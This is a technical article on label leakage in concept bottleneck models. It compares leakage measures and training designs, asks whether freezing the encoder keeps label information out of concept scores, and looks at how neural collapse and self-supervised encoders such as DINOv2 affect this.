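gap(ℓ) = F₁(scores, ℓ) − F₁(true values, ℓ)

LEAK = (1/kZ) Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0)

Z is 1 minus the average F₁ of the classifiers that use true values. Dividing by it makes the maximum 1.

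The first few true concepts should predict the label badly. If their scores predict it well, the scores must contain information from another source. Debole and colleagues give the example of celebrity photographs, where the label is "male" and the score for "young" responds to the name of a basketball team. In the two-species example, LEAK is 1 because either score alone separates the species perfectly.

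For birds, this requires 224 linear classifiers, which take little compute to train. Because they are linear, they would miss a code in which matching concept scores indicate species A. Bird species also have no natural order, so sorting the concepts by "correlation with the label" requires a convention for defining that correlation.

Debole and colleagues developed the measure to examine models whose concept annotations come from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, instead of from people. One such foundation model is CLIP, which maps images and text into a common space, so that the similarity between a photograph and the phrase "red wing" serves as the annotation. Another is Grounding DINO, a detector that marks where an object described in text appears in an image. The developer then trains the concept layer on these annotations or, in some designs, passes the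 similarities directly to the label predictor.

One study compared three designs that use foundation models instead of people to annotate concepts. It tested them on three datasets, using the same list of concepts for each design. People had already annotated these concepts, so true values were available. The foundation models' annotations sometimes differed considerably from the experts'. The resulting models often predicted the right label from poor concepts, and concept accuracy did not correlate strongly with the other measures of concept quality, including LEAK. LEAK, like CTL and ICL, compares the concept scores with true values, so a developer who replaces human annotators with a foundation model still needs some human annotations to check for leakage.

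### Probes on scores and embeddings

A probe needs no concept annotations, only the labels. Besides raw and rounded scores, Saralajew and colleagues also probed a model's internal concept vectors where it had them. They then calculated three differences in accuracy:

bypass gap = the model's own label accuracy − probe on raw scores

encoding gap = probe on raw scores − probe on rounded scores

embedding gap = probe on concept vectors − probe on raw scores

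The bypass gap is meant for models whose label predictor receives more than the concept scores. In a concept embedding model, each concept has one vector for "present" and one for "absent". The model mixes the two according to the score and passes the result to the label predictor. A reader sees "red wing: 0.95", but the prediction depends on the mixed vector, which can differ between two birds with the same score.

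The audit compared such a model with a jointly trained concept bottleneck model. It used both the majority-vote annotations and the original annotations, in which a single worker judged each photograph.

| Annotations | Model | Own accuracy | Raw scores | Rounded scores | Concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | bottleneck | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Majority vote | embedding | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
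| Per photograph | bottleneck | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| Per photograph | embedding | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

With per-photograph annotations, the embedding model has a bypass gap of 15.3 points. Its embedding gap of 16.3 points shows that the vectors contain the information missing from the scores. The probe on the vectors does as well as the model, so a weak probe is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy on the scores.

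The bottleneck model's bypass gap of 3.6 points in the first row is harder to interpret, because its label predictor receives only the scores and so cannot bypass them. Saralajew and colleagues point out that this label predictor was trained together with the encoder, while the probe was trained afterwards, which may explain part of the gap. It seems safer to treat a few points as the method's margin of error. By that standard, the embedding model's gap of 7.2 points with majority-vote annotations is suggestive, and its gap of 15.3 points is clear.

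The earlier BagNet results support a margin of that size. Without the label loss, the probe did about 3 points better on rounded scores than on raw ones. Rounding can only remove information, so this difference must come from how easily a linear probe fits the two kinds of input.

A small encoding gap does not rule out leakage either. In the first two rows, rounding lowers accuracy by less than one point, so the decimals add little. But the rounded scores still predict the correct species for almost 70% of the photographs. Whether that is too high depends on how accurately the true concepts would predict the species. Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers on the workers' per-photograph answers, and the best reached 37.5%.

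The bottleneck model trained on those same annotations reached 52.1% from rounded scores, nearly 15 points above the 37.5% reference. Some of this excess may be legitimate, because the workers made mistakes and a model can sometimes classify a wing more accurately than a hurried annotator did. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the centre of a plausible range, not a ceiling. The embedding model's rounded scores, at 38.8%, are close to that reference. Most of its additional information about the species is in the decimals removed by rounding and in the embedding vectors.

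### Intervention curves

An intervention curve shows how label accuracy changes as a person corrects one concept after another. If accuracy falls even though every correction is right, the label predictor was probably using information that the corrections erased. Plotting the curve requires true concept values and a rule for choosing which concept to correct next. The curve measures how the label predictor uses the concept scores, whereas a probe measures only what information could be extracted from them.

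Parisini and colleagues consider a poor response to interventions proof of leakage, but a model that responds well can still leak. The intervention curve also cannot separate label leakage from inter-concept leakage or show which concept is responsible. Concept embedding models that leak more may even respond better, because their training includes random interventions.

*Measuring What Matters* adds a control that makes the curve much more informative. An intervention replaces a concept's score with the correct value, which also discards any other information the score contained. To isolate the effect of discarding that information, the experimenters intervened with the model's own answers, rounded to 0 or 1. This corrects no mistakes, so any loss of accuracy comes from the discarded information.

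The test used drawings of robots of two fictional types, which differ in body parts such as the shape of the feet. Some of the foot shapes were deliberately left out of the concept list. The table shows the leakage scores of four architectures and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots selected for intervention.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Own rounded answers | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
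| Concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The concept embedding model gains 9.3 points when given true values, so an ordinary intervention curve would show no sign of a problem. The control shows that the model loses 18 points from having its vectors replaced, but the benefit of correct values more than offsets this loss.

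The bottleneck model has the opposite pattern. Its CTL shows that its scores contain some extra information about the label, but rounding them to yes-or-no answers changes nothing. Its label predictor learned from true yes-or-no values and apparently does not use the decimals. A positive leakage score therefore does not prove that the prediction depends on the leaked information.

The same benchmark includes a test on real photographs of 25 bird species, with the original annotations of all 312 attributes. When the experimenters corrected every concept, label accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% for a model trained on human annotations but fell from 84.8% to 44.5% for a model that took its concepts from CLIP. Judged only by label accuracy before the corrections, the CLIP model would have looked about twice as good. These figures come from a single training run, so their exact values are uncertain.

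On Derm7pt, a set of skin images, the CLIP-based model's score dropped from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections, then recovered to 68.8% once every concept was right. Comparing only the first and last scores would have missed the drop.

### Low leakage without faithfulness

ECBM has the lowest leakage scores in the robot table because, until someone intervenes, it predicts the label from the picture rather than from its concepts. As an energy-based model, it assigns a number to each combination of picture, concepts and label and looks for the combination with the lowest number. It uses a single encoding of the picture both to detect the concepts and to predict the label.

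Putting label information into the scores then does little to reduce the label loss. In a further test on four training runs, the experimenters removed the concept terms from ECBM's loss, and accuracy rose by about 8 points. The leakage scores in the table come from one training run, but more runs would not remove the cause, which lies in the architecture.

A developer should confirm that the label predictor bases its predictions on the concept scores before treating a low leakage score as a sign of faithfulness. The architecture may show this, and if it doesn't, the bypass gap can help. Researchers blur the wing in an image as a separate test of whether a "red wing" score responds to the wing.

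Other work measures faithfulness directly. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja study explanations derived from a trained classifier, and distinguish these from concept bottleneck models. Their measure, SURF, recalculates the classifier's output from the explanation alone, using a simple weighted sum of the concepts. The larger the difference between the recalculated and real outputs, the less faithful the explanation.

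SURF and two earlier measures were tested on three explanations: a perfect one, the same one with the importance of each concept replaced by a random number, and one with random concepts as well. SURF's error in the predicted probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0 to 0.86 and then to 0.88. One earlier measure still gave a perfect score when the importances were random, because it did not use them. The other gave the completely random explanation a better faithfulness score than the perfect one, because it trained a network flexible enough to recover the answer from random concepts.

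Kumar and Ahuja also criticise tests that delete a concept and check whether the prediction changes. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and it can produce an internal state so unlike those the classifier receives in practice that the classifier's output means little. Concept interventions carry a similar risk, which is another reason to include the control with the model's own answers.

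SURF would not detect label leakage in a linear bottleneck model if it received the exact scores. The label predictor is a weighted sum of those scores, so the recalculated output would match the model's perfectly, even though the scores encode the label. With rounded scores, the outputs differ. In the two-species example, "red wing present, curved beak present" gives each species a probability of 0.5, while the model gives the right one 0.98, so SURF's probability error is 0.48. Anyone measuring the faithfulness of such a model should therefore use the explanation in the form people will read.

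## What does freezing the encoder prevent?

Freezing the encoder stops the label loss from changing the encoder's weights. However, the label loss can still change the concept scores if it trains the concept layer, which comes after the encoder. To prevent this, a developer has to freeze both the encoder and the concept layer before fitting the label predictor.

### The procedure

1. Take an encoder h that nobody trained on the labels, and fix its weights. Run every photograph through it once and store the features h(x).
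2. Fit the concept layer g to the concept annotations and nothing else, by minimising Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(h(xᵢ)), cᵢⱼ) over g.
3. Fix g too, and store the scores s(x) = g(h(x)).
4. Fit the label predictor f to the stored scores, by minimising Σᵢ L_Y(f(s(xᵢ)), yᵢ) over f.

The labels y enter only in step 4, after the scores have been stored. So if neither the encoder nor the concept layer ever received the labels, a photograph's scores do not depend on the labels used to fit the predictor. Suppose a photograph scores 0.93 for "red wing" and 0.10 for "curved beak". If the developer shuffles the species names at random among the training photographs and repeats the procedure, the label predictor becomes useless, but the photograph's scores do not change.

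A developer can test whether the labels affect the concept scores by training the model twice from the same random seed, once with the real labels and once with shuffled ones, and comparing the scores on the test photographs. If the scores differ more than they do between two runs with the real labels, the labels are affecting them. A jointly trained model fails this test because the gradient on each score, (p − y)wⱼ, contains the label y.

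The developer has to shuffle the labels before they can influence the encoder or the concept annotations. If the encoder is already a trained species classifier and the developer shuffles only from step 1 onwards, the scores will not change, even though the encoder learned from the real labels. On CUB, the majority vote makes the concept annotations depend on the labels too, so the shuffle has to come before the vote.

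### Label information that remains

The "red wing" score can still carry any label information that was already in the features, so freezing the encoder does not ensure that the score comes from the wing.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a small dataset that shows this. Its points lie in four clouds on a plane. The concept says whether a point is in the upper or the lower half, and the label is arranged so that knowing the concept does not help to predict it. Suppose the concept layer simply squashes a point's height into the range from 0 to 1. The centres of the four clouds then get these scores:

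| Height | True concept | Label | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | absent | 0 | 0.12 |
| −1 | absent | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | present | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | present | 1 | 0.88 |

All four scores round to the right answer, and each one also identifies the label. The true concept carries no information about the label, so for these four points the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is 1, its maximum. The concept layer would still pass the shuffled-label test, because it never received a label.

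Lockhart and colleagues trained small networks on the concepts alone and predicted the label from the networks' concept scores with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The classifier was right 86% of the time with soft scores and 50%, or chance, with hard ones. In a second dataset, where the concept was absent from every example, it was right 98% of the time with soft scores and 47% with hard ones. Their explanation is that projecting the data onto a concept keeps part of the data's layout, which can be enough to separate the labels.

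*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) defines leakage so that it can occur even when the concept extractor is frozen. In its setup, the label depends only on an object's position, and the concepts are not supposed to describe position. The concept extractor is frozen before anyone fits a label predictor, so the label cannot influence the extractor. If the predictor still does better than chance, the concepts must contain information about position.

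Freezing the encoder prevents training on the label loss from adding more information about the species to the concept scores, which it would otherwise do wherever that lowered the loss. The scores then contain only the information that the concept loss happened to leave in them. The difference can be large, as it was for the single concept scores in Margeloiu and colleagues' knee x-rays.

### Three arrangements that all get called frozen

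**The label loss still trains the concept layer.** Here only the encoder is fixed, and the guarantee fails. Return to species A and B, which both have red wings and curved beaks, and suppose one of the frozen features, u, measures body size, with +1 for A and −1 for B. Let vⱼ be the weight that the concept layer gives this feature in the score for concept j. The label loss changes that weight through the gradient

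∂L_Y/∂vⱼ = (p − y) wⱼ sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) u

For a photograph of A, p − y is negative and u is positive. For a photograph of B both signs are reversed. The product has the same sign in both cases, so all the photographs move vⱼ in the same direction. Training can end with these inputs to the squashing function:

red wing: 2.02 + 0.92u

curved beak: 2.02 − 0.92u

This gives A the scores (0.95, 0.75) and B the scores (0.75, 0.95), which is the code that joint training could produce with a trainable encoder. Here it takes two extra weights. Freezing limits the concept layer to features that already exist, but a large pretrained encoder usually has some feature that separates two species.

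On two of its three datasets, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses image features computed in advance, so the encoder cannot change, and trains the layers above it with the concept loss and the label loss together. The paper also uses "freezing" to mean shielding the encoder from one term of the loss. The label loss may still reach an encoder that is frozen only in this second sense.

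A frozen backbone therefore does not necessarily prevent label leakage. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) places a trained concept encoder and an attention head on a frozen backbone. Its design guarantees that the input can affect the output only through the concept representations, which rules out a bypass. But each concept is a vector whose length encodes whether the concept is present and whose direction can encode how it appears. Label information can leak into that direction if the label loss trains the concept encoder.

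**The encoder and the concept layer are both fixed.** This is the procedure described above. It is the only one of the three arrangements that keeps the full guarantee, provided that neither the encoder nor the concept annotations were derived from the labels.

A developer may freeze the encoder's original weights but insert adapters, which are small trainable layers, between the existing layers. If the label loss trains the adapters, the features change with the labels, and the guarantee fails as it does with an unfrozen encoder.

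Normalisation layers are easier to overlook. They rescale features by a running mean and variance, which many training programs keep updating even when the weights are fixed. These averages are computed from the photographs, but the labels affect them indirectly if the program uses the labels to draw batches in which every species appears equally often. Storing the features once, as in step 1, rules out both problems.

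Even with a frozen encoder, label information can leak through checkpoint selection. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of the concept layer and keeps the one that gives the best label accuracy. Her choice depends on the labels, so the strict guarantee against leakage no longer holds. But picking one of 20 versions can convey at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the whole list of labels. Selection cannot train the concept layer to encode the labels, although it can favour a version that happens to leak more. Choosing the version by concept accuracy instead avoids the problem.

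Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, provide a published example of a small part that stays trainable. They look for recurring directions in the features of a frozen encoder and use these as concepts. A photograph's score for a concept is the similarity between its features and that direction, and it stays fixed. They then pass each score through a gate:

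gated score = max(0, sⱼ(x) − oⱼ)

The label loss trains the offset oⱼ, so shuffling the labels would change the gated scores and the list of concepts in the explanation. On ImageNet, the gates keep an average of 21 out of 3,000 concepts per image, so they strongly affect which concepts a reader sees. But they can do less harm than a trained concept layer, because each gated score is computed from one fixed score and an offset that is the same for every image. It therefore cannot carry more information about the label than the fixed score did.

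### Where the common designs belong

Freezing the encoder from the start is one way to keep the label loss from changing the concept scores. Sequential training also does this, while still letting the concept loss change the encoder, as long as the developer freezes everything that produces the scores before fitting the label predictor.

Independent and sequential training produce exactly the same concept scores and differ only in the label predictor. In sequential training, the predictor can learn to use any information in the decimals of the scores, which it never sees during independent training.

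A developer can convert a trained network into a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The developer first builds a concept bank, which holds one vector per concept in the encoder's feature space. To get the vector for "red wing", she can fit a linear probe to photographs annotated for whether they show red wings, or use the phrase's text embedding if the encoder is part of a vision-language model. She projects each photograph's features onto these vectors to get its concept scores, and then trains only the label predictor.

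The labels used in that last step cannot affect the scores. But the finished network was often trained to predict the same labels, so they had already shaped it before the conversion, and freezing it doesn't keep their influence out of the scores. The version that Sun and colleagues tested also connects the image features directly to the label predictor, so even scores free of label leakage would explain only part of the prediction.

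The name "label-free concept bottleneck models" is misleading, because these models only do without human concept annotations. A language model writes the list of concepts, and CLIP measures how well each photograph matches each concept. The developer aligns the features of a frozen encoder with these concepts, then fits a sparse linear label predictor. That last step uses the class labels as usual, and the encoder may have learned from them earlier.

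| Design | What trains the concept scores | Can the predictor's labels change them? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | concept loss and label loss | yes |
| Frozen encoder, joint head | concept loss and label loss | yes |
| Sequential or independent training | concept loss | no |
| Post-hoc | probes or text embeddings | no |
| Label-free | similarity to concept phrases | no |

Scores can contain label information even where the last column has a "no". Parisini and colleagues classify post-hoc and label-free models as sequential and expect them to leak in the same way, because the geometry of the embeddings may carry information about the task. A model's name is also not a reliable guide to how it was trained. The "Label-free" baseline in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* is trained jointly, so it belongs in the first row.

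### SupCBM, which uses the label to fight leakage

Sun and colleagues' model, SupCBM, freezes the encoder but deliberately trains the concept layer with the class labels. They claim that this eliminates leakage.

For each class, GPT-4 names five visible parts and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed beak". A fixed table M records which concepts belong to which class, with Mⱼₖ = 1 if concept j is on the list of class k and 0 otherwise. There is no trained label predictor. The model adds up the scores of the concepts on each list,

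ℓₖ = Σⱼ sⱼ Mⱼₖ

and predicts the class with the highest total. To annotate a training photograph, Sun and colleagues look only at the list of its true class and use CLIP to pick the two best descriptions of each part. They then train the concept layer on 0.7 times the concept loss plus 0.3 times the label loss.

Their argument compares the totals of two classes, a and b. Concepts on both lists add the same amount to each total and cancel out:

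ℓₐ − ℓ_b = Σ sⱼ (concepts only on a's list) − Σ sⱼ (concepts only on b's list)

The model can therefore tell a and b apart only by concepts that one has and the other lacks. The paper concludes from this that the model uses no information beyond the concepts.

The cancellation blocks the two-species code. If both species' lists include "red wing" and "curved beak", the scores (0.95, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.95) each add up to 1.70 for either species, so the difference between the two pairs has no effect. A trained linear predictor could have used that difference to tell the species apart.

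The argument does not show that the remaining scores measure the concepts they are named after. Suppose "red wing" is on the list for species A only. The label loss then pushes that score up for A and down for B, as in joint training. The annotations have the same effect, because "red wing" is not on B's list and so a photograph of B is never annotated with it, even if the bird's wing is red. The "red wing" score can therefore become a detector for species A instead of wing colour.

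SupCBM therefore fails the shuffled-label test in two places, because new labels would change both the annotations and the gradient. The disagreement is about what counts as leakage. Sun and colleagues say a model leaks if it separates classes by concepts that do not distinguish them, and the fixed table prevents much of that. If leakage is instead defined by comparing a concept's score with the true concept, SupCBM can leak through every concept that its classes do not share.

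The argument also doesn't fully support its conclusion that the model cannot separate class a from class b if a has no concepts of its own. The two classes' total scores are equal only if all of b's own concepts score exactly zero, which is rare with soft scores.

The SupCBM experiment does not settle whether the model's concept scores leak the label. The test removed the most important concepts step by step, on the assumption that a model without leakage would lose accuracy faster. SupCBM lost it fastest on both CIFAR-100 and a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. A linear model with random "concepts" kept the most accuracy after losing the top tenth of them, with about 20% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on the flowers. This shows that random concepts spread the information over many scores. But a model whose "red wing" score had become a detector for species A would also lose accuracy quickly once that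 score was removed. A fast drop means that the prediction relies on a few scores, which may or may not measure the concepts they are named after.

When they ran this test in 2024, they noted that the field had no quantitative measure of leakage. CTL now exists, and it could be used to compare SupCBM's scores with the true values on a dataset with human concept annotations.

### Why researchers freeze, and what they have measured

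Many designs freeze the encoder for reasons unrelated to leakage. Sun and colleagues mention the cost of retraining a large network. Schrodi and colleagues want to find the concepts that an existing network already encodes, which would make little sense if the network changed along the way.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue explicitly from leakage in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model orders the concepts by usefulness, so that a person with little time can check only the first few. They normally train it jointly, but as a check they also trained a version starting with the concept layer, with the stated aim of "removing gradient paths from the task loss into the concept representation". They call this a "zero-leakage protocol".

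The first phrase describes the guarantee accurately, but the second is too strong, as Lockhart and colleagues' four clouds show. As evidence, Chen and colleagues give concept accuracy and label accuracy, neither of which measures leakage. The sequential version did predict the species about as well as the joint one.

Parisini and colleagues give a related reason why hard models, which they train independently, cannot leak. Concept learning is separate from label learning, and the scores are rounded before they reach the label predictor. The four clouds suggest that rounding prevents much of the leakage, because separation alone left the label fully readable.

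*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* comes closest to a measured comparison. It reports leakage for one independently trained model and several jointly trained ones, all built on CLIP. The table gives CTL for the smaller version of CLIP. AG News and DBpedia contain only text, N24News contains news articles with pictures, and the CUB test uses 15 species with written descriptions added.

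| Dataset | Independent | CT-CBM (joint) | "Label-free" (joint) | f-CBM (joint, with leakage penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.028 | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.005 |
| DBpedia | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| N24News | 0.027 | 0.377 | 0.388 | 0.005 |
| CUB | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.026 |

On the first three datasets, the independent model leaks about 8 to 17 times less than the two ordinary joint models. On CUB it is no better than CT-CBM. The pattern is similar with the larger CLIP, except that the independent model has a CTL of 0.922 on AG News. That value looks like an error, since it contradicts the paper's statement that the independent model consistently leaks less than the two ordinary joint models.

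Some of the gap between the columns may come from differences other than the label loss. CT-CBM selects a subset of the concepts and has an extra connection that bypasses them during training, and the "Label-free" baseline uses a different concept loss.

The last column shows that a low CTL does not imply the guarantee. f-CBM is trained jointly, with a penalty on an estimate of what CTL measures, and it has the lowest CTL in every row. Its concept scores still depend on the labels and would change if someone shuffled the labels. The independent model has a slightly higher CTL but does have the guarantee, so it is the better choice for a developer who wants concept scores that the labels could not have shaped.

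None of these studies changes only whether the encoder is frozen and then measures leakage. The joint models in the table fine-tune CLIP, and Saralajew and colleagues' comparison on birds removed the label loss without testing a frozen encoder against a trainable one. An experiment that separated the two effects would need four models with the same starting weights, concepts and label predictor:

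| | Encoder frozen | Encoder trainable |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss only | the full procedure | sequential training |
| Concept loss and label loss | frozen encoder, joint head | joint training |

The bottom row would show how much of the leakage in joint training requires a trainable encoder and how much the concept layer can produce by itself. The left column would show what a developer loses by freezing the encoder but forgetting to freeze the concept layer. All four models should be judged with the same probe, fitted after training, to avoid the mismatch that Saralajew and colleagues noted.

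## Does it matter how the frozen encoder was trained?

Freezing preserves whatever the encoder has already learned. Two "red wing" scores from differently trained encoders can therefore depend on different things, even if a developer fits both to the same annotations in the same way.

Most frozen encoders have one of four kinds of training behind them:

| What the encoder learned from | Example | How the species could have shaped its features |
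|---|---|---|
| The labels to be explained | ResNet-18 fine-tuned on CUB | directly |
| A broad labelled collection | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | where its classes overlap with the species |
| Pictures with captions | CLIP | where a caption names the species |
| Pictures alone | DINOv2 | only through what the birds look like |

### An encoder trained on the same labels

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) build their CUB model on a ResNet-18 already fine-tuned on CUB. They follow the freezing procedure when they fit the concept layer to concept targets alone and then fit the label predictor, but the encoder had learned the species before either step.

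Their model identifies 86.7% of the birds correctly. This does not show that the concepts are enough to tell the species apart, because the encoder had already been trained to do that without concepts.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe what such optimisation does to the features. They kept training image classifiers after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training pictures, which is common practice because the loss can still fall. Across seven datasets and three architectures, they found the same four changes, which they call neural collapse:

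1. The features of all training pictures in a class gather at one point, the class mean.
2. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them.
3. The weights of the final linear classifier line up with the class means.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

Papyan and colleagues count better interpretability among the benefits. That is reasonable for the classifier itself, since "nearest mean" is a simple rule, but the first two changes cause problems for a concept head built on the same features.

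### What a concept layer can read from collapsed features

Let mₖ be the mean of species k, measured from the common centre and scaled to length 1. With C species, full collapse gives

mₖ · mₗ = −1/(C − 1), for k ≠ l

For CUB's 200 species, the cosine similarity between any two species is about −0.005, so they lie almost at right angles to each other. Two species with red wings are no closer together than a species with red wings and one with black wings.

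A linear concept layer can still score "red wing" perfectly on these features. Let aₖ be 1 if species k has red wings and 0 if it doesn't, and give the concept layer the weights v = Σₖ aₖmₖ. A photograph of species l then gets the score

v · mₗ = C/(C − 1) · (aₗ − ā)

where ā is the share of species with red wings. All red-winged species get one value and all the others get a lower one. But nothing in this calculation involves a wing. It would work just as well if aₖ recorded whether the bird's English name begins with W. The concept layer has learned a list of species.

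Suppose two bird species are equally common, species A has a curved beak and species B a straight one, and a branch hides the beak in a fifth of A's photographs. An annotator who judges each photograph separately marks "curved beak" in 80% of the pictures of A and in none of B. If the features have collapsed, the concept layer must give every photograph of A the same score for "curved beak", and the concept loss is lowest when that score is 0.8. The score is therefore 0.8 even in photographs where the branch hides the beak.

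When rounded, this score is right for 90% of the photographs, and all its errors are on photographs where the beak is hidden. The true concept value carries 0.61 bits about the species, while the score carries the full bit, so its CTL is 0.39. The label loss caused this leakage earlier, when it was used to train the encoder, and played no part in fitting the concept layer.

CUB's majority-vote annotations would mark the beak as curved in every photograph of A, so the same failure would not show up in either measure. The score could match the annotation exactly, giving a concept accuracy of 100%, and CTL would be zero because the annotation identifies the species as well as the score does. To detect the failure, someone would have to cover the beak in other pictures and see whether the score changed.

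A more flexible concept layer cannot repair this. Once the features depend only on the species, they contain nothing that differs between two photographs of the same species:

I(c; h | y) = 0

Here h stands for the encoder's features, c for the true concept and y for the species. The features no longer encode whether this bird's beak is visible, so no head can recover it.

### How far real encoders collapse

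Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training pictures, and CUB was not among their datasets. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran checked whether collapse also occurs on new pictures (*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2022). Their measure divides the spread of features within classes by the spread between class means, so a value near zero indicates collapse. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, for example, features collapsed on the training pictures but not on the test pictures.

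They also explain why complete collapse on new pictures is impossible. If every new picture landed on the mean of its correct class, even a network trained on only ten pictures would contain the best possible classifier. In their experiments, the features of test pictures collapsed more when the training set was larger. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, so the features of its test photographs probably still vary a fair amount within each species.

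Fine-tuning the encoder on species labels pulls the features of each species' training photographs toward a single point. Developers usually fit the concept layer to the same photographs, which in the extreme case amounts to fitting it to 200 points, one per species. The features of new photographs do vary within a species, but this variation is of limited help because the concept layer had no examples from which to learn which part of it comes from the beak. A photograph whose features lie between those of two species will get a "curved beak" score between theirs. The score then reflects how much the bird resembles the curved-beaked species as a whole.

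A developer who has to use such an encoder could fit the concept layer to photographs the encoder wasn't trained on. Taking features from an earlier layer might also help, although Hui and colleagues found preliminary signs that some collapse occurs there too. They also found that, in some settings, more collapse made the last layer's features worse for a different task. Fine-tuning on species may therefore damage the features a concept head needs, because recognising concepts is a different task from recognising species.

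### Broad labels and captions

An encoder trained on ImageNet has never received CUB's labels, but some ImageNet classes are birds that also appear in CUB, such as the goldfinch and the indigo bunting. For these species, ImageNet training is close to training on the CUB labels. But ImageNet puts all hummingbirds into one class, while CUB separates several species. ImageNet training therefore pushes the encoder to discard the features that distinguish those species, including throat colours that a concept head might need. The same frozen encoder can thus provide too much information about some species and too little about others.

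The overlap can also be complete. ImageNet100, a common test set for concept models, takes its 100 classes from ImageNet. A ResNet-50 with the usual ImageNet training has therefore learned all the labels that a concept head on ImageNet100 is supposed to explain, even without fine-tuning.

Caption-trained encoders are common in this field. Debole and colleagues list six designs that take their concepts from image-text models, and four of them use CLIP. CLIP is trained to make a picture's features similar to those of its caption. A caption like "goldfinch on a feeder" works much like a species label, while "small yellow bird with black wings" supplies concepts. CLIP is therefore more like an encoder trained on species if its captions often name the bird, but none of these studies counts how often they do.

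Captions also omit most of what is in a picture. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason for training without captions, which "only approximate the rich information in images". A caption-trained encoder may represent a feature such as the curve of a beak weakly because few people write about it.

### What changes when the encoder learns from pictures alone

DINOv2 is a family of image encoders from Meta that learn by self-supervision, which means that the training signal comes from the pictures themselves. Training uses two versions of the network, a student and a teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. Each receives a different crop of the same photograph and turns it into probabilities over a set of unnamed categories that form during training. The student learns by minimising

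−Σ pₜ log pₛ

where pₜ and pₛ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. A second loss of the same form works on small patches. Training hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and the student has to match the teacher's output for the hidden ones.

This process uses no species labels, so the features pass the shuffled-label test. A third term in the loss also penalises small distances between nearest neighbours, which pushes the features of different pictures apart. This makes the encoder less likely to collapse all photographs of a species to one point, so the features are more likely to retain whether a particular beak is visible.

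But the two main losses could lead the encoder to mix concepts. If one crop contains the wing and the other contains the head, the student can match the teacher only by using what the two crops have in common, which includes the kind of bird. The patch loss encourages mixing more directly, because when the hidden patch contains the beak, the student has to predict the beak's features from the rest of the bird. A "curved beak" score on such an encoder might therefore be high for a bird whose beak is behind a branch, even though the encoder was trained without labels. This would have to be tested, since a real branch is not the same as a patch removed during training.

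Classes can also remain easy to separate when the encoder is trained without labels. On ImageNet100, Tapli and colleagues fitted a linear classifier directly to the features of several encoders. It reached 92.7% accuracy on DINOv2, which is self-supervised, and 91.3% on a ResNet. This does not show that self-supervision separates classes better, because the encoders differ in more than their training signal. Members of a class look alike, so a good description of a picture will usually reveal its class.

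### Labelled benchmarks in the choice of pictures

In *DINOv2*, Oquab and colleagues chose the 142 million training images by starting from existing datasets and searching a large pool of web images for similar ones. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) correctly describes this selection as based on visual embeddings "rather than labels", and names ImageNet and Google Landmarks as the starting datasets. The list in *DINOv2* is longer and includes CUB.

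| Starting dataset | Its own pictures | Share of the final 142 million |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (both versions, with similar web images) | 14.2 million included unchanged | 79% |
| CUB training set (similar web images only) | 5,994, used only for the search | 0.7% |

For CUB, Oquab and colleagues grouped the web images into 100,000 clusters by visual similarity and drew images from the clusters that matched more than three CUB photographs. This produced 1.3 million images, which they cut to one million. They used other labelled benchmarks, including sets of flowers, cars, aircraft and pets, in the same way.

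DINOv2 was trained without labels, and the search did not use the labels of these datasets, so the shuffled-label test still gives a clean result. But the benchmark did influence which images were chosen. A million images were added because they resembled the birds in CUB, which probably makes bird species easier to separate in DINOv2's features.

Oquab and colleagues removed near-duplicates of test pictures from the web images, but they included ImageNet unchanged. The encoder may therefore have been trained on some of the CUB test photographs that also appear in ImageNet, though without their species names. For a cleaner test, a developer could use iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs that Oquab and colleagues used for evaluation but not to select training data.

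### Concept heads on self-supervised encoders

Tapli and colleagues also built concept heads on DINOv2 and on Franca, a self-supervised encoder from 2025. GPT-3 supplied the list of concepts for ImageNet100, and an image-text model produced a target for each concept by comparing the picture with the concept's name. The team trained a two-layer concept network to reproduce those targets from the encoder's features, then fitted a linear label predictor to the concept scores. They also trained this predictor to imitate the linear classifier on the raw features.

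| Encoder | Linear classifier on the features | Concept head, across four image-text models |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 89.3% to 92.2% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 88.4% to 93.7% |
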